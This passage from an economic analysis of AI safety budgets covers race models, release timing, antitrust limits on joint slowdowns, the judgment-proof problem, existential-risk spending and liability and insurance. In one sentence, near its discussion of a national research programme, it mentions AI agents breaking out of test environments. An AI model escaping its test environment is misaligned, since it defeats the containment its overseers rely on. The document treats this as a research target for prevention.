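Suppose that every dollar the illustrative firm spends on safety beyond its rival's budget also costs it a dollar of lost lead. The last dollar of its budget then has to avoid $2 of losses instead of $1, so the condition for the best budget becomes (αz + 1)² = αvL/2. Since αvL is 10:

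z* = (√5 − 1) / 0.02 = about $62 million

The best budget falls from $108 million to about $62 million, and the chance of an incident rises from 3.2% to 4.5%. If each safety dollar cost the firm $9 of lost lead, it would make the most money by spending nothing on safety.

An identical rival makes the same calculation. In this table, one firm gains whatever lead the other loses:

| Firm's budget | Rival's budget | Firm's net benefit | Rival's net benefit |
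|---|---|---|---|
| $108M | $108M | $234M | $234M |
| $108M | $62M | $187M | $261M |
| $62M | $62M | $215M | $215M |

Each firm earns more by spending $62 million, whatever the other does. If both do so, neither gains a lead, and each earns $19 million a year less than if both had spent $108 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms would gain from agreeing to spend $108 million each, but either could then earn another $27 million a year by breaking the agreement.

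How much of its lead a firm loses depends on the type of safety work. Adding a filter after launch may barely reduce the lead, while a long round of tests before launch may reduce the lead's value by far more than a dollar for each dollar spent.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

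If none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount, ε, raises that chance by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway. The gain, ε × se/μ, equals the loss, ε/n, when:

s = μ / (en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When μ is 2 and e is 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of a disaster:

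| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because teams that know they are almost level can win with a small cut in safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e. When e is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.3 accepts a 70% chance of disaster, because if it were any safer, the runner-up would cut its own safety and overtake it. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

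The race becomes safer when losing is less painful. With two teams and public capabilities, halving e lowers the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, propose reducing e by having all the firms promise to donate much of any enormous profits they make from AI. Suppose the winner gives away half its profits, and every firm values the donation at 80% of what winning the money would be worth. A leader with a lead of 0.3 would then raise its safety level from 30% to 54%. Bova and colleagues find that firms would often benefit from joining the scheme, but warn that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

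Some experimental evidence suggests that a team's position in a race affects how safely it develops AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress but built up risk, and falling behind led people to make them. Boards and engineers may behave differently from volunteers in a game, but the safety budget of a firm that has just lost its lead probably needs the closest watching.

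### A prize that isn't worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of firms affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

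Above a critical number of firms, the danger is so great that even the winner should expect to be worse off, yet the firms keep racing. For example, suppose AGI would earn the winner $100 billion if it is safe, but has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $200 billion. Winning is then worth:

60% × $100B − 40% × $200B = −$20B

If a rival wins, the firm still faces the catastrophe and has no chance of the prize, so its expected loss is $80 billion. It would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if others will build it anyway, winning is $60 billion better than losing. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works.

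The effect of limiting firms' computing power also depends on how many firms there are. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes AGI safer, because the firms spend part of the extra resources on safety. A tax on chips could therefore make a race between a few firms slower but more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers or a cautious public AI project can help in some cases. But the critical number depends on the size of the prize and the catastrophe, which nobody can measure well, so a regulator would struggle to know whether the number of firms was above or below it.

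### Releasing too early or waiting for a rival

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms with new AI products that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its product now, or test it and release later. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half the market after the other enters. A firm that releases an unsafe product withdraws it and pays for part of the harm.

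Suppose the whole market is worth $100 million in each of two periods, an unsafe product costs its maker $450 million, and there is a 20% chance that a product is unsafe. Releasing it untested loses $10 million on average in the first period (80% × $100 million − 20% × $450 million). If tests find every fault, the firms together would earn the most by waiting. But going first also brings a larger market share later if both products turn out to be safe. Suppose the chance of that is 72%, because the firms build their products in similar ways:

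| Share kept by the first firm | Expected gain from going first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $21.6M | Both release untested |
| 60% | $7.2M | Both release untested, or both wait |
| 55% | $3.6M | Both wait |

At 80%, the gain is larger than the $10 million loss, so each firm releases early regardless of what the other does. Both end up $5 million worse off than if they had waited. At 60%, the gain is smaller than the loss from being the only firm to release early. But if both release early, they share the market and each loses only $5 million, so a firm that expects its rival to release early will do the same. Choi and colleagues call this the fear of missing out.

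Firms can also wait longer than is best for their profits. Suppose any flaw in one firm's product is also in the other's, the chance of a flaw is 24%, tests find only 80% of flaws, and the first firm to release keeps 55% of the market. If both release now, each expects to earn $22 million. But a firm that lets its rival go first learns from the rival's release whether the products are safe, and expects $34 million. The rival expects only $10 million, so neither goes first, and each earns about $19 million. But when an unsafe product would do great harm to the public, Choi and colleagues generally find that society is better off if both firms wait.

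They recommend setting liability at the right level and reducing the advantage of going first, possibly by making it easier for customers to switch providers. They think direct rules on releasing risky products may be justified where governments can't do this.

Qi (2026) argues in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that mandatory delays meant to prevent early releases can lower quality. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and Qi labels it "preliminary and incomplete". In the main example, the first firm to release gets 70% of the market, and competition leads both firms to release when their models reach about 32% of the highest possible quality. The best point for society is about 93%. According to Qi, if firms had to wait between announcing a model and releasing it, and couldn't change the model during that time, they would announce earlier to keep the same release date. A wait half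 as long as the original development time would cut quality to about 17%.

This result looks doubtful. In Qi's profit formula, the wait reduces the value of every announcement date by the same percentage, so the most profitable date shouldn't change. Firms would still announce at 32%, and customers would get the same model later. Still, a delay does little for safety if the developer can't fix anything while it waits. Qi accepts that quality would improve if the developer could keep working during the wait, and prefers a minimum quality standard.

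### When competition makes firms safer

Competition can also raise the return on safety, because customers can leave for a rival after an accident. Suppose an incident would cost the illustrative firm another $5 billion, on average, in customers lost this way. Its expected loss doubles to $1 billion a year, and the best budget rises from $62 million back to $108 million, even though each dollar spent on safety still reduces the firm's lead by a dollar's worth. The effect is weaker if a government responds to the accident by restricting every firm, because customers then can't simply switch.

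Customers also reward safety, but only if they can judge it before they buy. If each safety dollar won 50 cents of profit from the rival, the best budget in the original race would rise from $62 million to $79 million.

A firm with a long lead can give up some of it for safety. Anthropic did this when it held back Mythos, and a firm only a few weeks ahead could not have waited as long without losing first place.

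### Slowing down with and without a common rule

Two firms may slow down without an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that safety research advances steadily but more slowly than the firms could develop AI, and that a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. If profits would grow by 20% a year with racing and 12% with keeping pace with safety research, both firms would be better off keeping pace if racing carried a constant disaster rate of more than 8% a year.

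Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Holding back works because each firm can see the other's progress and respond, so speeding up gains almost no lead. If a firm can hide its best model for a while, it can get further ahead before its rival notices, which makes restraint harder to maintain.

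Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't react to each other. AI firms can react, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide for a long race. That result supports putting independent evaluators inside the laboratories, as long as rivals learn enough from them to know whether anyone has sped up.

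Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a common rule could reduce the risk of catastrophe. The paper considers three laboratories racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a rule, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three adopted the same limit on the share of computing power used for capability research, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%. If only one laboratory adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these figures illustrate the difference between the policies rather than predict it.

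In Gan's model, safety audits don't stop the race. Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Even if every laboratory had to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75% to 54%. Laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published every advance immediately, because none could get ahead. But in practice they would withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use the ones they published.

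### What AI companies have done

Anthropic's published safety policy used to commit the company to pausing development or delaying releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Qi quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that restraint by one firm "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals kept going.

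In July, senior employees of several AI laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company will let in outside evaluators on its own, but will take the other steps only if the whole industry does.

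One explanation is that the firms really are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm would spend too little on safety when acting alone, but would sincerely want a rule that bound everyone. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a firm doesn't have to be public-spirited to want this rule, because the firm would benefit too.

The other explanation is that "only if everyone does" is a convenient excuse. A firm that makes this offer gives up nothing while rivals refuse, and it can keep racing while sounding responsible. Rules that suit today's leaders could also keep out new competitors. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Chinese state media suspected another motive, because Amodei also wrote in his essay about widening the US lead over China.

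We can't tell from public statements which explanation is right, since sincere and cynical firms would both call for common rules. But Kaplan's claim is too strong if these models are roughly right. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down when one firm makes a believable commitment to caution, and Gan finds that they slow down somewhat. One firm's restraint would help, though less than a common rule.

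Actions that set a company back are better evidence. Anthropic held back Mythos and delayed its next model in November without waiting for an agreement, which counts against the idea that its concern is only an excuse. But it chose the length of both delays itself. According to thezvi, its prospectus describes AI that helps build better AI as central to its business and warns that the company will lose to rivals without such AI. The evidence fits a company that will give up some of its lead for safety but won't stop competing.

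A firm could make its offer to slow down easier to test by publishing exactly what its rivals would have to do first and how outsiders would check it. If the rivals met the conditions and the firm carried on as before, everyone would know the offer had been an excuse.

### Whether firms may agree to slow down

Even sincere firms may not be allowed to agree to slow down together. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to limit output or innovation. A separate law on joint research gives only partial protection. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) describes similar worries among US competition lawyers.

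Four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to each company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani. To win, they will have to show that the essay and the replies to it amounted to an agreement, rather than several companies announcing similar views.

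The companies could argue that an agreement would make AI safer, but US courts have been unsympathetic to this defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society said that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court would not accept that competition itself was the problem. In Europe, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The European case is a weaker precedent against the AI companies, because the carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, whereas an AI slowdown would be meant to protect it.

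Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that the laboratories could discuss joint limits on their pace, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start giving the public more confidence in its safety. He is probably right about outside evaluators, since a firm can invite them in by itself. Joint limits on speed carry much more legal risk without government approval. A government could remove most of that risk by setting the limits itself, since each firm would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal with its rivals. However, the Trump administration rejected an exemption, and the president called the danger of AI taking over the world a hoax.

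## Losses that the firm does not bear

Even a firm with no rivals would spend less on safety than is best for society, because it pays for only part of the harm its AI systems cause. Some victims have no practical way to recover their losses from the firm. If claims exceed everything the firm owns, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear the remaining losses.

### Harm that victims can't recover

Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to write convincing messages and steals $300 from each of 100,000 people. They lose $30 million in total, but few would sue the chatbot's maker over $300. If they sued together, they would have to show that the chatbot made the fraud possible and that its maker should have prevented it. Other victims have signed contracts that cap what an AI vendor owes them. If an attacker uses an AI model in a cyberattack on a bank, shops that can't take payments may lose sales and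 have no legal claim against the firm that made the model.

A careful firm may also not be liable for the harm it causes. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, but under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so the victims of a careful firm's accidents recover nothing from it.

Assume that the illustrative firm's incidents cost other people nine times as much as they cost the firm, and that these people can't recover any of it. The total expected loss is then $5 billion a year, of which the firm bears $500 million. With the total in the budget formula, αvL is 100 instead of 10:

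z* = (√100 − 1) / 0.02 = $450 million

The firm's own best budget is still $108 million. Spending $450 million would eliminate the $234 million a year that the firm earns with the smaller budget. But the extra $342 million would prevent about $1.08 billion a year in losses to the firm and everyone else combined.

### When the losses exceed what the firm owns

Lawyers call people "judgment proof" if they can't pay what a court orders them to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this affects their behaviour. Someone who owns $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is the most they can lose.

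In Shavell's model, a party chooses how much care to take, x, and more care lowers the chance of an accident, p(x). If an accident costs L, the best level of care for society minimises:

x + p(x)L

A party that bears only y of the loss and cares only about its average costs minimises x + p(x)y instead. This is the Gordon–Loeb calculation with a smaller loss.

Suppose the illustrative firm can pay at most $11 billion, and that this is everything its owners have to lose, including future profits. The $1 billion incident costs the firm as much as before, but the $41 billion incident now costs it only $11 billion. Its expected loss falls from $500 million to:

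9% × $1B + 1% × $11B = $200M

Now αvL is 4, so the best budget falls from $108 million to $50 million. In an earlier example, the risk of bankruptcy raised the firm's best budget because its owners had $100 billion of future profits to lose. The effect of bankruptcy risk on the budget therefore depends on whether the owners have more or less to lose than the incident would cost.

The next table combines the limit on what the firm can pay with the harm to other people.

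| Losses counted in the budget | Expected loss | Best budget | Chance of an incident | Expected loss that remains for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's, up to $11B per incident | $200M | $50M | 5% | $2.5B |
| The firm's, in full | $500M | $108M | 3.2% | $1.6B |
| Everyone's | $5B | $450M | 1% | $0.5B |

At the $50 million budget, the last dollar spent saves the firm $1 and society as a whole $25. A firm can therefore calculate its return correctly and still spend only a ninth of what would be best for society.

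Making the firm legally responsible for all the harm would close only part of this gap. The incidents would then cost $10 billion and $410 billion, but the firm could pay only $11 billion of the $410 billion. Its expected loss would be $1.01 billion and its best budget about $175 million.

Shavell also found that a party with few enough assets takes no care under strict liability. The illustrative firm would take no care if it could pay at most $500 million. A start-up that builds agents on someone else's model could easily own less than that, and a large company could put a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets.

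### Too many risky products

A limit on what firms can pay also encourages them to sell products that should not be on the market. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million of assets, which might build a nuclear power plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

Suppose a product would earn the illustrative firm $200 million a year before safety spending and incidents. This example leaves out harm to others that the firm would never have to pay for. With the $11 billion limit, the firm spends $50 million a year on safety and expects to lose $100 million to incidents, so it makes $50 million. But the full expected loss is $250 million, so the product causes a net loss of $100 million a year to the firm and others combined, before counting what customers gain beyond the price they pay. Even with the best safety budget, safety spending and expected incident losses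 would total $266 million a year, so the product would be worth selling only if customers gained at least $66 million a year more from it than they paid.

Shavell found that a negligence rule does more than strict liability to make firms careful when they can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Suppose all the firm's losses are legal claims, and the courts require it to spend $108 million on safety. If it complies, it owes victims nothing, so its total cost is $108 million. If it spends only $50 million, it also expects to pay $100 million in claims, for a total of $150 million. Complying remains cheaper as long as the firm can pay more than about $3.5 billion.

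But the firm would still sell the harmful product, because it would make $92 million a year while victims bore an expected $158 million of losses. The courts would also have to know that $108 million was the right amount, which would be hard when AI firms themselves can't estimate the risk well.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a response to Shavell, reaches the opposite conclusion about the two rules when care costs money, as most AI safety work does. Shavell assumed that taking care doesn't use up the money available to pay victims. This assumption makes little difference for the illustrative firm, because $108 million is only about 1% of the $11 billion it could pay, so the firm still spends more under the negligence rule.

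The limit also makes insurance less attractive. At a fair price, full cover for the $41 billion incident would cost the firm $410 million a year before any safety spending. About $300 million of that would pay for losses the firm could not pay itself. Shavell concluded that a firm concerned only with average costs would buy no cover, and that a more cautious firm would buy it only if it had enough assets to protect.

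### A company worth $800 billion

Very large companies can be judgment proof too. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) builds on the writer Dean Ball's point that catastrophic risks often dwarf "the balance sheet of any individual firm". In its hypothetical example, a company worth $800 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, so the expected loss to society is $500 million.

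Much of the company's value is goodwill, so Baker assumes that $400 billion of claims would bankrupt it and puts its own expected loss at $40 million. This is probably too low, because the owners would also lose the goodwill. With the full $800 billion at stake, the expected loss is $80 million, which is still less than a sixth of society's. A company's incentive also grows with its value, and Anthropic's owners have more to lose than Baker's example assumes, since the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion after its listing in November 2026.

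Baker calculates that the company would spend $13.3 million on safety, while society would want it to spend $35.2 million. The second budget is less than three times the first, even though society's expected loss is 12.5 times the company's. His figures imply that every $20 million cuts the risk tenfold, so a little more spending removes most of the remaining risk. Spending reduces risk less effectively at the illustrative firm, so its budgets differ much more. To estimate how far a real firm's spending falls short, we would need to know how much further spending would reduce the risk and how much harm the firm can ignore.

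### What society would pay to avoid a catastrophe

If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue the firm or pay damages. The people at an AI firm would die too, but Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees are less than one in a million of the people at risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, therefore asks how much a whole society should spend, even if its members care only about themselves.

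Jones compares the problem with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output by limiting their activity to avoid it. He accepts that the comparison is loose, and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

His model uses the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use values of about $10 million, which is around 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumes in a year.

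If s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Jones takes 1% as the risk of extinction. For effectiveness he uses 0.01, which means that spending 1% more would lower the risk by 0.01% of its current level, from 1% to 0.9999%. The result is:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Doubling any of the three inputs doubles this result, but effectiveness is by far the least certain. Jones varies the value of life only between $5 million and $15 million. He calls an effectiveness of 0.01 plausible but does not measure it, and his more detailed model gives values from about 0.06 to 0.7.

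In that model, the risk arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending one full year's output would remove half of the removable part. If society spends a share s of its output each year, the remaining risk is:

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10s)

Jones finds that the best share is 15.8%, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He then changes one input at a time:

| Change to the inputs | Best share of output per year |
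|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5M | 8.3% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's output removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |

Halving the risk has the same effect as halving the value of life, because the model multiplies the two. When spending is very effective, the best share to spend falls because society needs less money to remove most of the risk.

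Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1%, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. That fraction depends on the ranges Jones chose, such as letting the removable share of the risk vary from zero to 100%, so it doesn't mean there is a one in three chance that safety spending is worthless.

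### Ten years of costs

The 15.8% looks much too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Someone who consumes $56,000 a year and gives up 15.8% of it for ten years pays about $88,000. Their risk of death falls by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to count ten years of spending when it calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year when it calculates the cost.

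If we count all ten years of cost and keep the other inputs the same, the best share is zero. It becomes positive when the initial risk is above about 2.4%, and at a risk of 5% it is about 8% of output a year. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates of the risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but those estimates were not limited to the next ten years.

The simpler calculation needs the same correction. Spread over ten years, 1.8% of one year's output is 0.18% a year, or about $50 billion a year for the United States. The two calculations now give different answers on whether to spend anything, because they make different assumptions about how much risk the first dollars remove. In the detailed model, the first $290 billion (1% of a year's US output) removes only 0.7% of the removable risk. If researchers could find much cheaper ways to reduce the risk, a smaller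 programme would be worth funding even where a huge one isn't.

### Caring about other people

Society should spend more if people care about anyone besides themselves. Jones adds one future generation, as large as the current population. He values each future life at twice the remaining life of an average American, who is about 40, because the future person has a whole life ahead. This triples the value of avoiding extinction and raises the best share from 15.8% to 29.5%. With ten years of costs, the best share rises from zero to about 2.7%.

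An extension of Jones's model uses foreign aid to estimate altruism. The amount that governments spend on aid that saves strangers' lives implies a value for those lives, and the extension applies that value to everyone an AI catastrophe would kill. This raises the best share from 1.8% to about 4%. The extension starts from Jones's simpler calculation, so it probably needs the same correction for time. Foreign aid is also an imperfect measure of altruism, because governments give it partly for diplomatic reasons.

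### Other uses of the money

One objection is that the money could save more lives elsewhere. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) pointed out that some global health charities save a life for about $5,000, while Jones's model values a life at $10 million, 2,000 times as much. Impatient_Longtermist agreed, but replied that Jones was writing for governments, which normally value their own citizens' lives at about $10 million when they assess a policy.

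The two figures also measure different things. The $10 million is the most a government would pay to save a life, while the $5,000 is what a charity actually pays. A fairer comparison would hold AI safety to the charities' $5,000 per life. A $10 billion programme would then have to save two million lives on average, which means cutting the risk of everyone dying by 0.025 percentage points. A $500 billion programme would have to cut it by 1.25 points, which is impossible if the risk is only 1%. The objection is therefore stronger against the largest budgets, although the charities couldn't spend $500 billion at $5,000 per life either.

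### How fast the field can grow

The field of AI safety could not use such sums quickly. At the $1 million per person assumed earlier, $50 billion a year would pay for 50,000 people, more than 130 times the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai counted at the leading laboratories. If the field started at $1 billion a year and doubled its spending every year, it would take more than five years to reach $50 billion, which is over half of Jones's ten-year period.

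Estimates of current spending are poor too. Impatient_Longtermist cites a figure of just over $100 million worldwide for 2024. On the illustrative assumptions used earlier, Anthropic's safety research alone would use computing power worth more than four times that amount each year by 2026. A claim that the field needs a thousand times more money may therefore be out of date or based on only part of the field's spending.

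Some kinds of safety spending can grow much faster than the number of researchers. AI agents can use large amounts of computing power on problems they can measure, and firms can accept longer delays. Most of what Americans "spent" on avoiding Covid-19 was activity they gave up, so a large budget in Jones's model could likewise consist mostly of slower AI development.

### A national research programme

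Governments must set research budgets without knowing how effective the research will be. Break-even analysis can help by calculating the smallest benefit that would cover the cost. A 2026 study applied this method to a major national investment in research on the trustworthiness, safety and security of AI. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), a discussion page about the study, the study examined whether the investment would be worthwhile under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

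To see how the method works, take an invented US programme that costs $10 billion a year. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts all federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, so the programme would be roughly three times as large. It would also be 1,000 times the $10 million a year that the government's own centre for testing AI receives, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Any one of these benefits would cover its cost:

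| Benefit | Amount needed each year |
|---|---|
| Fewer deaths, at $10M per life | 1,000 |
| Lower chance of a disaster that kills 1% of Americans | 0.03 percentage points |
| Lower losses from AI accidents and misuse, if these cost $200B | 5% |
| Higher output because people can rely on AI for more tasks | 0.03% |

The programme could also break even by producing smaller amounts of several benefits. The $200 billion in the table is invented, and the true cost of accidents could be much higher or lower. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) addresses this uncertainty by comparing a country's net benefit from AI across scenarios with different costs from AI risks.

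The research may not reach these thresholds, even though they look low. A 0.03-point fall in the chance of a disaster is far too small to observe, so the government would have to judge the programme by other results, such as whether its methods stop agents from breaking out of test environments. It would also have to check that the research wasn't replacing work that firms would have paid for anyway.

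## Raising the private return through liability, insurance, subsidies and rules

The illustrative firm would spend $108 million a year on safety, while $450 million would be best for society. Governments can narrow this gap with liability, subsidies and rules. In the formula total cost = S(z)L + z, L is the loss the firm bears from an incident and z is its safety spending. Liability raises L, a subsidy lowers the price of z, and a rule sets a minimum for z. Insurance replaces an uncertain loss with a premium, which can strengthen or weaken the firm's incentive to spend on safety, depending on how the insurer sets the premium.

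### Liability

Suppose a new law makes the firm bear half of the $5 billion a year that its incidents are expected to cost everyone. Its expected loss rises from $500 million to $2.5 billion, so αvL rises from 10 to 50:

z* = (√50 − 1) / 0.02 = about $304 million

The chance of an incident falls from 3.2% to 1.4%. The extra $196 million of safety spending prevents about $870 million a year of losses to the firm and everyone else. The firm is about $390 million a year worse off because it spends more on safety and pays more to victims.

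The law works much less well if the firm can't pay in full. Half of the rare incident's total cost is $205 billion, but the firm in the earlier example could pay at most $11 billion. With that limit, the new law raises the firm's best safety budget only from $50 million to $117 million.

Legislators also have to choose between strict liability and negligence. Of the $2.5 billion in the example, $500 million is the firm's own losses and $2 billion is what it would owe to victims. Under a negligence rule, it owes the $2 billion only if it was careless. If the courts know that $450 million is the right amount to spend on care, a careful firm spends that and expects $50 million of its own losses, for a total of $500 million. A careless firm's total would be at least $657 million. The firm therefore spends $450 million on care, more than it would if it were strictly liable for half the harm.

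But courts are unlikely to know the right amount to spend on safety. If they accept $150 million as enough, the firm will spend no more, and the chance of an incident will be 2.5%. Under strict liability, a court needs to know only what harm the firm caused. The firm also pays for accidents that happen despite its care, which gives it a reason to hold back a product that it can't make safe at a reasonable cost.

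Causes can also be hard to prove. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent starts several others, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was lawful and nobody chose to copy anything, so a court may find no one at fault. They suggest that courts treat a system's safety measures as evidence of how careful the people behind it were. A safeguard would then prevent some accidents and help the firm defend itself after others.

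In the United States, people harmed by AI still rely mostly on ordinary state law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a business group's plan for the new Congress calls for AI liability rules. Congress has not passed any. Section 230, a 1996 law, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* cites a Moody's Analytics report that this protection may be less useful to AI companies because their systems help create the content. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further than US law, making producers strictly liable for defective software, including AI, put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims still have to show that the product was defective, although courts can presume this in some technically complex cases.

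### Damages for catastrophes that nobody could compensate

Ordinary liability fails for the worst disasters, because no firm could pay the damages and the courts might not survive to order payment. In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that when a firm's AI causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the risk the firm took.

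The illustrative firm's rare incident would cost everyone $410 billion, of which the firm could pay $11 billion. The part that it could never pay has an expected cost of:

1% × ($410B − $11B) = about $4B a year

If four smaller, related cases went to court each year, punitive damages of $1 billion in each would charge the firm for the whole risk in advance. If the only warning were the $1 billion incident, which has a 9% chance each year, the damages would have to be about $44 billion, four times what the firm could pay. Weil's proposal therefore works best for risks that produce many small warnings.

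The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that hadn't happened, which even the firm can barely do. US courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. A $1 billion award for a $10 million harm would be 100 times the ordinary damages. Legislators could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, but not the constitutional limit.

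### Insurance

Suppose an insurer pays all the illustrative firm's losses for a fixed premium of $500 million a year. Safety spending then saves the firm nothing, so its most profitable safety budget is zero. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. An insurer can reduce it by leaving part of each loss with the firm or by lowering the premium when the firm becomes safer.

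| Insurance | Best budget | Chance of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| None | $108M | 3.2% |
| Full cover, fixed premium | $0 | 10% |
| Fixed premium, but the firm pays 20% of each loss | $21M | 7.1% |
| Full cover, premium reflects half of any fall in risk | $62M | 4.5% |
| Full cover, premium reflects the whole fall in risk | $108M | 3.2% |

Even a perfectly priced policy only brings the firm's safety spending back to $108 million. Insurance can raise spending more when a firm could not pay for its own accidents. With the $11 billion limit, the firm spends $50 million on safety. It would spend $108 million if the law made it insure against the full $41 billion loss and the premium reflected its safety.

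Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, concludes that insurance helps most where firms would otherwise take too little care, for example because they can't pay for the harm they cause, are racing competitors or have overconfident founders. It adds less for faulty products, because customers already punish the firms that sell them. Insurers can reduce harm in spite of moral hazard by inspecting their customers, refusing to cover those that don't follow good practice, paying for safety research and even lobbying for stricter laws. But some have underpriced their policies to win business, and others have encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information.

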